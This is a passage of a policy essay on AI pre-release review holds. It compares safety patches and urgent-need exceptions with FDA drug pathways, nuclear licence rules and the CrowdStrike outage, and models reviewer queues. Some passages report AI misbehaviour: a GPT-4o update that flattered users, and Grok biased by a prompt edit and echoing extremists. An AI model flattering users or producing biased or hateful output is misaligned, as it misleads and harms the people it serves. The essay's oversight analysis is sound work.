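The safest fix is usually to go back to a version the reviewer has already cleared, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The reviewer has test results for that version. The developer still has to check whether the newer version fixed some other hazard, because going back would reintroduce it.

A tighter filter or access limit leaves the model unchanged. The developer might block attack requests formatted as spreadsheets, or let only verified security firms ask for hacking help. These restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, and a badly written filter might break the service, but blocking more requests doesn't give anyone a new ability.

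A new system prompt can affect every conversation, sometimes in ways its author did not foresee, but developers can withdraw it quickly. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted the instruction because xAI lets them read the prompt, and the company then removed it, according to Fortune (2025).

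Retrained weights carry the most new risk. The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section changed models' behaviour on subjects the training data didn't cover. Training a model to refuse malicious spreadsheets might make it refuse ordinary accounting work or weaken its refusals elsewhere, and the developer can only find out by testing.

xAI's response to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which it blamed on outdated instructions, shows how a fix can be broader than the fault. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and traced them to three lines by experimenting with the instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. Another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI disabled the bot's replies and removed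 the outdated instructions.

Besides turning off the replies and deleting the old instructions, xAI said it had restructured the entire system. The Decoder reported that the new prompt included instructions for Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media are biased. These additions could have caused problems of their own. The repair also did not cover every model. xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3, but The Decoder found a similar one in the prompt for Grok 4, which allowed such statements if they were well supported.

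The incident is also a reason to be careful with rollbacks, since it began when old instructions reappeared in a newer system. A developer going back to a cleared version should restore all of its weights, prompt, tools and filters, because the reviewer tested them together.

### Protective changes in medicine and nuclear power

US regulators already let companies make some protective changes without the usual wait, as the FDA does for warnings on drug labels. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70, eCFR) requires a company to get approval before making a major change to an approved drug, and to notify the FDA 30 days before making a moderate one. The company can report minor changes once a year. The FDA explained that it sorts changes this way because some are much more likely than others to affect a drug's safety or effectiveness.

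Most drug label changes count as major, but a company can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its notice, called a supplement. FDA (2008) confirmed that the company must have enough newly acquired evidence to suggest that the drug causes the harm. The supplement must explain the change and include the final printed label.

The FDA reviews the supplement while the new label is in use, and the regulation sets no deadline for the review. If the agency disapproves the supplement, the regulation lets it order the company to stop distributing the product. That provision refers to drugs made with a manufacturing change, so it is less clear how it applies to a label.

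Under the label rule, a company can strengthen a warning at once but generally needs approval before weakening one. An AI hold could treat safeguards the same way, letting a developer tighten a filter on its own authority but requiring the reviewer's agreement to loosen it again.

A company running a clinical trial must normally submit a change of plan to the FDA and get approval from an institutional review board, the committee that protects participants. But the federal regulation 21 CFR 312.30(b) allows the company to act at once to eliminate "an apparent immediate hazard" to participants, provided it notifies the FDA and the board afterwards. If several people collapse after a higher dose, for example, the doctors can stop giving that dose the same day.

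A change does not qualify for the exception just because it is meant to make the trial safer. UCSF's *Protocol Amendments* lists a new test to reduce the risk of a side effect among the changes that need an ordinary amendment. Universities also set their own conditions for using the exception. The University of Wisconsin–Madison expects researchers to use it rarely and gives them five business days to report a change in studies of experimental devices, or 14 in other studies. They must explain why they could not wait for approval.

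If the FDA objects to a change, it can stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. In 1987 the FDA explained that it needed to be able to do this quickly because a trial could start 30 days after notice and later change significantly with no advance notice. An AI reviewer that allowed same-day patches would need a similar power for the same reason.

The emergency route for amending a nuclear plant's license is less like a safety patch than its name suggests, because the trigger is lost electricity. Under 10 CFR 50.91, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can use it when delay would force a plant to shut down or cut its power, or would stop it from restarting or raising its output. The owner still cannot make the change until the NRC approves it, but the NRC skips the notice, 30-day comment period and chance to request a hearing that it normally offers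 before approval. It publishes a notice after it issues the amendment, and people can then comment or request a hearing to challenge the change. The NRC can also issue orders to the plant.

An emergency amendment must involve "no significant hazards consideration". Under 10 CFR 50.92, this means the amendment must not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analysed for the plant, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If it would do any of these, the NRC must offer a hearing first, even in an emergency, unless the public is in imminent danger. The owner must also explain why it could not avoid the emergency. If the owner caused the emergency by applying late, the NRC will not waive the notice and comment period.

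A different nuclear rule, now 10 CFR 50.54(x), is closer to a safety patch. In a letter to Congress, the NRC described the proposal for this rule, which would let plant operators depart from their licence in an emergency when public safety immediately requires it, as long as they report the departure promptly.

### The CrowdStrike update

Security companies have long had a fast route for protective updates, and on 19 July 2024 one of those updates caused a worldwide outage. CrowdStrike had sent it out to help Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack, detect new attack techniques. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a mistake there can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows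 machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two release processes. The company tried new versions of Falcon's code on its own machines, then on those of early adopters, before offering them to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Frequent updates about new threats, which CrowdStrike regarded as configuration data rather than code, went through automated checks and then straight to customers.

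According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from February, when the company defined a new detection feature with 21 inputs but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four updates accepted any value for the last input. One of the two additions sent on 19 July required a particular value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing input. The automated checker had passed the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

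CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Many machines that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to download the correction, and people had to repair some of them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

Since then, CrowdStrike has tested each addition separately and released it first to a small group, widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can choose when and where to install these updates. The company also added checks on the number of inputs and hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

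If CrowdStrike had first sent the original update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped it just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company might have taken longer to notice so few crashes, but the damage would still have been far smaller. It had relied partly on the success of earlier updates, none of which had tested the faulty input. It had also put a whole class of changes through a lighter process because of their form. A reviewer that exempted filters and prompts simply because they aren't weights would be doing much the same.

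### A test for patches

No US law or published AI framework contains a test for safety patches, but one could be assembled from these cases. A developer could release a patch on the day it gives notice, provided that:

- the patch only reduces what the model can do, who can use it, or how much harmful output it produces;
- it adds no features;
- the developer notifies the reviewer on release;
- the developer releases it in stages; and
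- the reviewer examines it afterwards, by a fixed deadline.

The first condition is the hardest to verify. Reverting to a cleared version or tightening a filter will usually meet it. For a new prompt or retrained weights, the developer would have to compare the patched model with both the version it replaces and the baseline, testing for every serious danger, including the one being fixed. The developer and the reviewer could agree on these tests in advance, as in the change plans for AI medical devices.

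Suppose a developer retrains its model to stop the spreadsheet attacks. The new version refuses 99% of those requests, up from 20%, but only 91% of requests for help with biological weapons, down from 98%. If users send 1,000 spreadsheet requests and ten weapons requests a day, total harmful answers drop from about 800 a day to 11, but answers about biological weapons rise from one every five days to almost one a day.

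This patch fails the test because it increases one kind of harmful output. A rule based on the total would allow it, and a more careful rule would need someone to decide, probably within hours, how many hacking answers are as bad as one answer about a pathogen. The developer would do better to install a filter against spreadsheet requests that evening and send the retrained model for review. If no filter works, the developer could ask for an urgent decision, much as a drug company can ask the FDA to speed up its review of a major change for public health reasons. Until the reviewer decides, the developer may have to restrict access or take the service down.

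A quick comparison can catch a large drop in refusals. With about 160 weapons requests to each version, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 98% to 91%. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 97% would take about 3,800 requests to each version, so small losses could go undetected on the first day. The later review could look for them.

The ban on new features stops a developer from bundling a product launch with a repair. If the spreadsheet fix came with a new web browser, the developer could release the fix now and put the browser through the ordinary process. In the Grok case, disabling the replies and deleting the old instructions would have qualified for immediate release. The new instructions for Grok to trust its own values and assume media bias would not have qualified, because they did more than remove a fault.

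The notice should describe the hazard, the fix and the test results, and name any other models that may have the same flaw. The reviewer would have to keep the notice confidential for a while, since it could help attackers exploit the flaw. Voluntary notice can be slow. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

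The notice should also give the date the developer learned of the hazard. The NRC can discourage late applications by refusing to use its emergency procedure, but an AI reviewer that refused a late patch would prolong the harm to the public. It would do better to accept the patch and fine the developer for the delay.

Releasing a patch in stages leaves some users exposed a little longer. If the developer gives it to 1% of users for two hours, then 10% for four hours, then everyone, the delay is equivalent to leaving all users unprotected for about 5.6 hours. A 30-day hold would leave them unprotected for 720 hours. Attackers might look for accounts that don't have the patch yet, so the developer could give it to suspicious accounts first.

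The deadline for the later review might be a week for retrained weights and longer for a simple filter. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the patch should stay in place, because removing it would bring back the original hazard. If the reviewer finds a fault in the patch, ordering its removal would also restore the spreadsheet attack, so the reviewer needs to be able to require a different fix or suspend the model.

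### Fixes made during a hold

The reviewer may also find a flaw before release. Suppose a 30-day hold begins on 1 March, the reviewer reports a flaw on 21 March, and the developer delivers a fix on 26 March. The release date depends on how the fix affects the 30-day count.

| Rule | Earliest release | Days left to test the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The clock restarts when the fix arrives | 25 April | 30 |
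| The clock pauses from 21 to 26 March | 5 April | 10 |
| The clock runs on | 31 March | 5 |
| The clock runs on, with at least seven days after the last change | 2 April | 7 |

Restarting the clock gives the reviewer a full period with the changed model and encourages developers to find problems before they give notice. But in this example, agreeing to a fix delays the release by 25 days, which gives the developer a strong reason to dispute the finding. If the hold ends without a clearance decision, as under Senator Warner's July bill, combining a restart rule with same-day patches would also reward developers for releasing models they know to be faulty. A developer could leave the flaw alone, release the model on 31 March, and issue the fix as an urgent patch the next day.

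With a pause, the developer loses only the days it spends on the fix, so it has good reason to work quickly. The FDA's 30-day rule for moderate drug changes is similar. If the agency tells a company that information is missing, the company can't distribute the changed drug until it supplies the information, but the rule does not require a new 30-day wait. A pause has two weaknesses. A reviewer who wants more time can get it by asking for small changes, and a flaw reported on 29 March would leave only two days to test the fix, however long the fix took.

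If a fix doesn't change the hold's end date, it doesn't delay the release, so the developer has little reason to resist making one. But the developer can also deliver the fix on 30 March, leaving the reviewer only one day to test it. The reviewer could then refuse clearance, if it has that power. Otherwise, it might stop asking for changes late in the hold, because an untested fix could be worse than a flaw it understands.

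A minimum period after the last change avoids most of these problems. With a seven-day minimum, the developer can release the model on the original date or seven days after the final change, whichever is later. A fix delivered by 24 March causes no delay, and a later one delays the release by a few days. The minimum could be two days for a filter and two weeks for retrained weights. If the developer adds a feature while fixing the flaw, the hold should restart. Otherwise, the developer could use the fix to release an unreviewed feature.

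## Expedited drug pathways and what they show

A developer might also ask for early clearance because people urgently need its model, even if the model is new and possibly dangerous. Hospitals under cyberattack, for example, might want a model that finds the flaws in their software before the attackers do. The FDA has handled similar requests since the AIDS epidemic, when dying patients could not wait for ordinary drug trials. It has four long-standing programmes for speeding up important drugs, and in 2025 it added a much faster pilot.

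The FDA chooses drugs for these programmes mainly because patients need them, without first deciding that they are low-risk. In the decision rule for AI holds, such a drug is like a release with a large D, the loss from each day of delay, but not necessarily a small p, the chance that the model is dangerous.

In the earlier example, the screen caught 80% of dangerous models. Waiting another 20 days prevented an expected loss of $22.6 million and cost $20 million, so the hold continued. If the model would also save hospitals $3 million a day, waiting would cost $80 million, and the reviewer should end the hold. But 4 of every 886 models that pass the screen are still dangerous. The hospitals' need justifies taking that risk but doesn't reduce it, so the reviewer has more reason to watch the model after release.

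### What each programme shortens

Before selling a new drug in the US, a company normally tests it on people in three phases of trials. It has to wait 30 days after notifying the FDA before it starts the first, and all three together take years. The company then applies for approval and, unlike a merging company, can't go ahead without it.

*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) explains that the four older programmes act at different points in this process. Two of them give the company earlier and closer contact with the FDA. *Fast track designation* is for drugs that treat a serious condition and could meet an unmet need, and a company can qualify with laboratory or animal data. *Breakthrough therapy designation* requires early evidence from patients that the drug is substantially better than existing treatments. Senior FDA managers then help the company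 plan its remaining trials, including which patients to enrol and what to measure.

*Priority review* starts only when the application arrives. The FDA aims to decide in six months instead of the standard ten if it expects the drug to be a significant improvement. The company submits the same evidence either way.

*Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug after showing that it affects a surrogate, a measurement that predicts a benefit to patients but isn't itself a benefit. For an HIV drug, the surrogate might be the amount of virus in the blood, which changes long before anyone can count the deaths the drug prevented. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit.

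Most new drugs now go through at least one of these programmes. *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review* (Monge, Sigelman and colleagues, 2022), a study by FDA staff, found that the share rose from 42.3% in 2008 to 74.5% in 2021, counting each approved use of a drug separately. In the table, the priority review shares come from *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs* (Zhu and Liu, 2022), and the others from *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023). Many drugs go through more than one programme.

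| Programme | What a drug needs to qualify | What changes | Share of new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track designation | Serious condition, potential to meet an unmet need | More contact with the FDA, which can review the application in parts | 35% (2015–2022) |
| Breakthrough therapy designation | Early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement | Senior FDA staff help plan the trials | 32% (2015–2022) |
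| Priority review | Expected significant improvement over existing treatment | Six-month goal instead of ten | 48% (2007–2017) |
| Accelerated approval | Serious condition, advantage over existing treatment, effect on a surrogate | Proof of benefit comes after approval | 19% (2015–2022) |

Expedited programmes save the most time before the FDA receives an application. Wong and colleagues found that drugs in at least one expedited programme, not counting priority review, spent a median of 6.0 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 years for the rest. The median was 4.9 years with accelerated approval and 5.2 with breakthrough designation. Fast track designation made no statistically significant difference. These comparisons are between different drugs, so they don't show how long the same drug would have taken without an expedited programme.

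Chandra and colleagues matched breakthrough drugs with similar ones, including drugs from before the programme began in 2012, and estimated that the designation cut development time by 23%. Inexperienced companies gained most, perhaps because they most needed advice on designing a trial. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for this work, so senior staff had to find the time.

The programmes therefore save time by giving a drug more attention or by collecting some of the evidence later. A reviewer who copied only the shorter deadline would leave out the extra attention that makes it workable. An AI equivalent of breakthrough designation would start months before the hold, when the reviewer and developer would agree on tests and fix the software needed to run them. The hold itself might then be short because much of the work would already be done.

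Need can also be interpreted broadly. MDedge reported on research that found that drugs that were not the first of their kind drove the growth in expedited approvals. In 2008 the FDA gave priority review to Latisse, a treatment for sparse eyelashes.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a pilot that aims to decide on drug applications in one to two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a company with a voucher can submit its application in parts and gets more help before it applies. The ordinary review team makes a recommendation, then discusses it with a council that includes senior officials. The agency says the standards for approval are the same.

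A drug can qualify by responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment or meeting a large unmet need. It can also qualify if the company brings manufacturing to the US or makes the product more affordable. A domestic factory may be worth having, but it doesn't affect whether two months is long enough to examine the drug.

The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by June 2026, and its page listed nine approvals by mid-July. One was for Hernexeos, a lung cancer drug, which the agency approved for a new group of patients 44 days after the company applied (FDA, 2026). BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner's Priority Program* (2026) adds that the FDA had already approved the drug for other patients the previous August, so the reviewers had earlier work to draw on. The FDA both shortened the review and postponed some of the evidence. It granted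 accelerated approval based on an early-stage trial, and the company still has to confirm the benefit.

A voucher did not guarantee a quick or favourable decision. The agency rejected bitopertin, a treatment for a rare blood disorder, after four months.

Critics objected most to how the FDA chose the drugs. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 came from companies that had made drug-pricing deals with the White House, and argued that the programme's legal basis was unclear. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that political leaders were making the approval decisions almost entirely by themselves. The FDA says its ordinary drug and biologics centres make those decisions. Affordability was one of the published criteria, so the pricing deals don't prove favouritism, but that criterion also makes favouritism hard to rule out.

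Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that by November the agency appeared to have stopped awarding vouchers. McGovern (2026) notes in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency had awarded none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, although the health department maintains that the pilot is ongoing. A fast track that depends on officials' discretion can disappear when the officials change, as merging companies found in 2021 and drug companies have now found too.

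### Whether faster drugs cause more harm

The best-known warning about fast drug review concerns deadlines rather than these programmes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs.

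The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed, corrected them and added newer data, but the pattern remained. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 approved near the deadline, 15% later left the market or received a boxed warning (the FDA's strongest), compared with 5% of the other 226.

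Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Such small numbers help explain why the two sides argued over individual records. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found a similar pattern in a partly overlapping period. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, counting safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and public safety alerts. About a third of the drugs had at least one. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), and drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate (1.15 to 4.21).

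But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of other drugs, which suggests that haste isn't the whole problem. More likely, reviewers finish early when the evidence is clear and are still arguing near the deadline when it isn't. The deadline may push them into approving a doubtful drug, or doubtful drugs may be riskier no matter when the FDA approves them. The data can't separate these two explanations.

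The drug evidence gives more reason to worry about a ten-day track for AI holds than about ending a 30-day hold on day 10. A reviewer on the ten-day track may stop because it has run out of time, while one that ends a 30-day hold early has chosen to stop because it is satisfied.

Brennan (2017), in *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*, describes a study by Sana Mostaghim, Joshua Gagne and Aaron Kesselheim. They matched 96 expedited drugs with 96 non-expedited drugs of the same class approved within three years of them. The expedited drugs had 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, 38% more than the 0.68 for the others (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%). That is roughly one extra change per drug every four years. Changes to the two most serious kinds of warning were 48% more frequent, though the confidence interval was wide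 (7% to 106%).

More label changes for expedited drugs could be a good sign if the FDA finds more side effects because it watches these drugs more closely. Doshi (2017) considers this possibility in *Speed vs safety in the FDA’s new drug approvals*, but sees no particular reason to think the FDA spends extra resources on monitoring them.

A later study of cancer drugs gives the idea some support. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, looked at 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. Closer study may have uncovered more problems, or the FDA may have required safety analyses for drugs it was already worried about.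 The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval.

The newer studies also have conflicting results on breakthrough drugs. Zhu and Liu followed 338 drugs approved from 2007 to 2017 and found that, at any given time, those with breakthrough designation were 83% more likely to have their first safety event. Drugs in three or more programmes had about four times the risk of a first serious event, but the confidence interval was very wide (1.7 to 10.2). Drugs with priority review alone had a 40% lower risk of a first safety event than ordinary drugs, but their risk of serious events was not significantly different.

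Chandra and colleagues, one of whom works at the FDA, found no increase in harm from breakthrough drugs. They counted reports of adverse events per patient, which matters because doctors may adopt a breakthrough drug quickly. If 100,000 people take a drug in its first year instead of 10,000, a side effect that affects one person in 20,000 is likely to appear sooner, even though the drug is no more dangerous. But doctors and patients report only some adverse events, so a count per patient can still miss harm.

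None of these researchers could assign drugs to a programme at random. Expedited drugs tend to treat sicker patients, and the FDA will knowingly accept a more toxic drug for a fatal cancer than for hay fever. Many of the drugs also work in new ways, so doctors have less experience with them. Matching drugs by class removes only some of these differences. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* cites a study that found no increase in safety alerts or withdrawals among drugs authorised in Europe through two expedited routes from 1999 to 2009.

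On balance, the studies give little reason to blame a shorter review by itself. Priority review, which changes only the FDA's timetable, has the most reassuring record. The results look worse for accelerated approval and for drugs that go through several programmes, because in those cases the FDA often has less evidence when it decides.

### When the proof comes after approval

Accelerated approval deliberately leaves a question open, so its value depends on whether later trials answer it. The trials before approval are often small. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined 32 uses of drugs that received accelerated approval from 2009 to 2018. The main trials behind those approvals had a median of 164 patients per use and lasted a median of 10 months. The confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients.

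Many confirmatory trials finish late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, because it is already earning money and a bad result could end sales. Patients may also be less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

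By April 2025, the FDA had converted the original approvals of 33 of Mooghali and colleagues' 52 cancer drugs to ordinary approval. Another 11 were off the market for that use, and 8 were awaiting a decision. Conversion is limited evidence of benefit to patients, because the FDA can accept another surrogate measure as confirmation. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 that, of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up, 63% had become ordinary approvals. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of the 46.

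Withdrawal was sometimes slow even after a drug clearly failed its confirmatory trial. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results released in 2019 from a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women showed no benefit. In 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

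The most disputed case is aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. A later analysis of more data suggested that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

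Biogen had applied for ordinary approval, but in June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid as the surrogate. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The drug clearly removed amyloid, but the two trials had not settled whether that helped patients. Scans showed brain swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose, compared with 10% on placebo.

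Three advisers resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, which it attributed to a change of priorities, so the trial never produced a result. The evidence for the idea behind the surrogate is stronger than the evidence for aducanumab, since a trial of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, found that it slowed decline by 27%.

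The FDA had changed its basis for approval after seeing the trial results. A surrogate is most trustworthy when the regulator chooses it before seeing the results. An AI reviewer would repeat the mistake if it told a developer that its model must reduce successful attacks on a test network, then cleared the model after it failed that test because it had produced impressive bug reports.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's terms, which can include enrolment targets and milestones, by the date of approval. Companies have to report progress about every six months, and a company that does not pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law. The act also lets the FDA withdraw a drug more quickly. The company can still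 meet officials and appeal in writing, but it cannot insist on the long hearing process that kept Makena on sale.

These powers address the right weakness, because the regulator has the most influence while the company is still waiting for approval. It is too early to know how much they have improved the trials, because many trials take years and the record only begins in 2022.

### AI models released on grounds of need

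A model for cyber defenders is probably the strongest candidate for a need-based exit from an AI hold. Suppose a developer has a model that finds serious flaws in hospital software and writes patches for them, and criminals are already exploiting some of these flaws. On day 5 of a 30-day hold, the developer asks to release the model immediately.

Hospitals' need for the model doesn't require a general release. A claim of urgent need usually supports release only to the people who have that need, under conditions that suit them. Similarly, the FDA's expanded access program lets some seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial while the drug remains off the market. The trusted-partner stage under Executive Order 14409 could give hospitals access to the model in the same way.

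A developer could make a similar claim for a model that helps design treatments during an epidemic, although the same knowledge might help someone make a pathogen. The claim that a release is urgent because a foreign competitor is about to launch is much weaker. Like the voucher criterion for domestic manufacturing, it may reflect a national interest, but nobody can identify patients or hospitals that will suffer if the model is released on day 30.

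The developer should not be the only judge of the benefit. The FDA asks whether a drug improves on existing treatment, and an AI reviewer could ask what the model adds to tools that hospitals already have. If the model finds 40 serious flaws in a set of test systems and existing tools find 37 of them, the case for urgency rests on the other three. The NSA may be able to judge how attackers would use the model, but hospital security staff and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are better placed to judge whether it helps defenders. The secure test-bed in Senator Warner's July bill would give them somewhere to test the model.

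Even then, the number of flaws is only a surrogate for the benefit that matters, fewer successful attacks, which nobody can observe within a short hold. A hospital that can install ten patches a week gains little from a list of 200 flaws unless the list puts the right ten first.

A staged release could provide something like a confirmatory trial. The developer might offer the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing hospitals, and to the rest two months later. The number of hospitals needed depends on the outcome measured. Suppose 60% of hospitals normally fix a certain kind of flaw within 30 days, and the model raises that to 75%. About 150 hospitals in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome is successful break-ins, and the model cuts the two-month rate from 5% to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 in each half for the same chance of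 detection. The reviewer might have to accept the rate of fixes as evidence at first and keep counting break-ins for longer.

The trial has to begin before the public release. Once every hospital can use the model, there is no comparison group, and attackers may be using it too. Researchers could still compare attack rates before and after the launch, but criminals change their methods for many other reasons. This is the best argument for copying the 2022 drug reform and requiring the trial to be under way before clearance.

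A trial in hospitals would also measure only the benefit to hospitals. In medicine, the person who takes the drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, and a patient with no other treatment may reasonably choose a large risk. A model that protects hospitals could help someone attack a water company that never agreed to the risk. The reviewer would need separate evidence of misuse, such as the developer's records of suspicious requests and reports from companies that have been attacked. If the developer publishes the weights, it will have no records of how people use their own copies.

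Early clearance might also make users too confident in a model. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which doctors overestimated how well a drug worked when it carried the "breakthrough" label. If the government cleared a model early on grounds of need, a hospital could similarly assume that the government had found it safe. The published decision should state plainly which tests the reviewer had not finished.

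Emergency use authorisation shows that the FDA can reverse a need-based decision quickly. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, although there was little evidence that it helped them. Large trials that were already starting found no benefit, and the agency revoked the authorisation in June, eleven weeks after granting it. Makena, by contrast, remained on sale for about four years after its failed trial. Hydroxychloroquine's authorisation was easier to revoke under the emergency law, and the trials produced results soon after it was granted.

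A reviewer that clears a model because it is needed should allow only hosted access until the evidence is in, so that the developer can still withdraw the model if a trial goes badly.

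## Reviewer workload and the drift to routine approval

A fast track affects how long every developer waits, including those that can't use it, because the same people usually review all the files. It can also affect how carefully they review. If nearly every file is harmless and everyone wants a quick release, reviewers may stop looking closely enough to find the exceptions.

### What a fast lane does to a queue

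Suppose one team reviews every release, one file at a time. In an average 30-day month it receives four minor variants, which take 1.5 days each, and one new model that needs a full review of 18 days. That makes 24 days of work, so the team is busy 80% of the time. Files can still wait a long time because developers don't coordinate their launches. A minor variant that arrives just after the team has started a full review waits nearly 18 days before anyone opens it.

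If files arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait before a review starts:

R = (a₁t₁² + a₂t₂²) ÷ 2

Average wait = R ÷ (1 − u)

- a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of minor and full files that arrive per day (4/30 and 1/30).
- t₁ and t₂ are the days each review takes (1.5 and 18).
- u₁ = a₁t₁ and u₂ = a₂t₂ are the shares of the team's time that each kind of file takes (0.2 and 0.6), and u is their total (0.8).
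- R is the average time until the team finishes whatever it is working on when a new file arrives.

R can also be calculated directly. A new file has a 60% chance of arriving during a full review, with an average of 9 days left, and a 20% chance of arriving during a minor one, with an average of 0.75 days left, so R is (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 0.75) = 5.55 days. Dividing R by 1 − u, which is 0.2, accounts for the files already in line. If the team takes files in order of arrival, minor and full files both wait about 28 days on average.

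Now suppose the team always takes minor files first, though it never interrupts a review it has started. The waits become:

Minor files: R ÷ (1 − u₁) = 5.55 ÷ 0.8, or about 7 days

Full files: R ÷ ((1 − u₁)(1 − u)) = 5.55 ÷ 0.16, or about 35 days

The team does as much work as before, but priority makes the new model, which is the riskier file, wait a week longer. This may still be worthwhile, since the combined wait for an average month's five files falls from 139 days to 62.

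Dropping some tests from the review of minor files can shorten the wait for every file. Suppose this cuts the time per minor file from 2.25 days to 1.5. At 2.25 days, the team would be busy 90% of the time, and the average wait in a single queue would be about 57 days. Saving three days of work a month would halve that wait.

| Arrangement | Wait for minor files | Wait for full files |
|---|---|---|
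| One queue, minor reviews take 2.25 days | 57 days | 57 days |
| Minor files first, 2.25 days | 8 days | 82 days |
| One queue, minor reviews take 1.5 days | 28 days | 28 days |
| Minor files first, 1.5 days | 7 days | 35 days |

Priority lengthens the wait for full files, but the lighter review shortens it by more. A reviewer that made both changes at once would see the wait fall from 57 days to 35 and might wrongly conclude that priority had helped. The formulas do not account for what the dropped tests would have found.

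The same arithmetic also makes a shorter full review tempting. If the team spent 12 days on each new model instead of 18, the average wait in a single queue would fall from 28 days to about 6.

With priority for minor files, a new model waits 35 days on average and then spends 18 days under review, or 53 days in all. If the hold lasts 30 days and the developer can release without clearance, a model with an average wait is on the market before anyone opens its file. If release requires clearance, the developer waits the full 53 days and complains. Under both designs, officials have a strong reason to ask for shorter reviews.

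More staff would help without that drawback. If a second team handled only full reviews, minor files would wait a few hours on average and new models about two weeks. Real waits would probably be longer than any of these figures, because developers often launch at about the same time and some reviews run over.

### The US reviewer in late 2026

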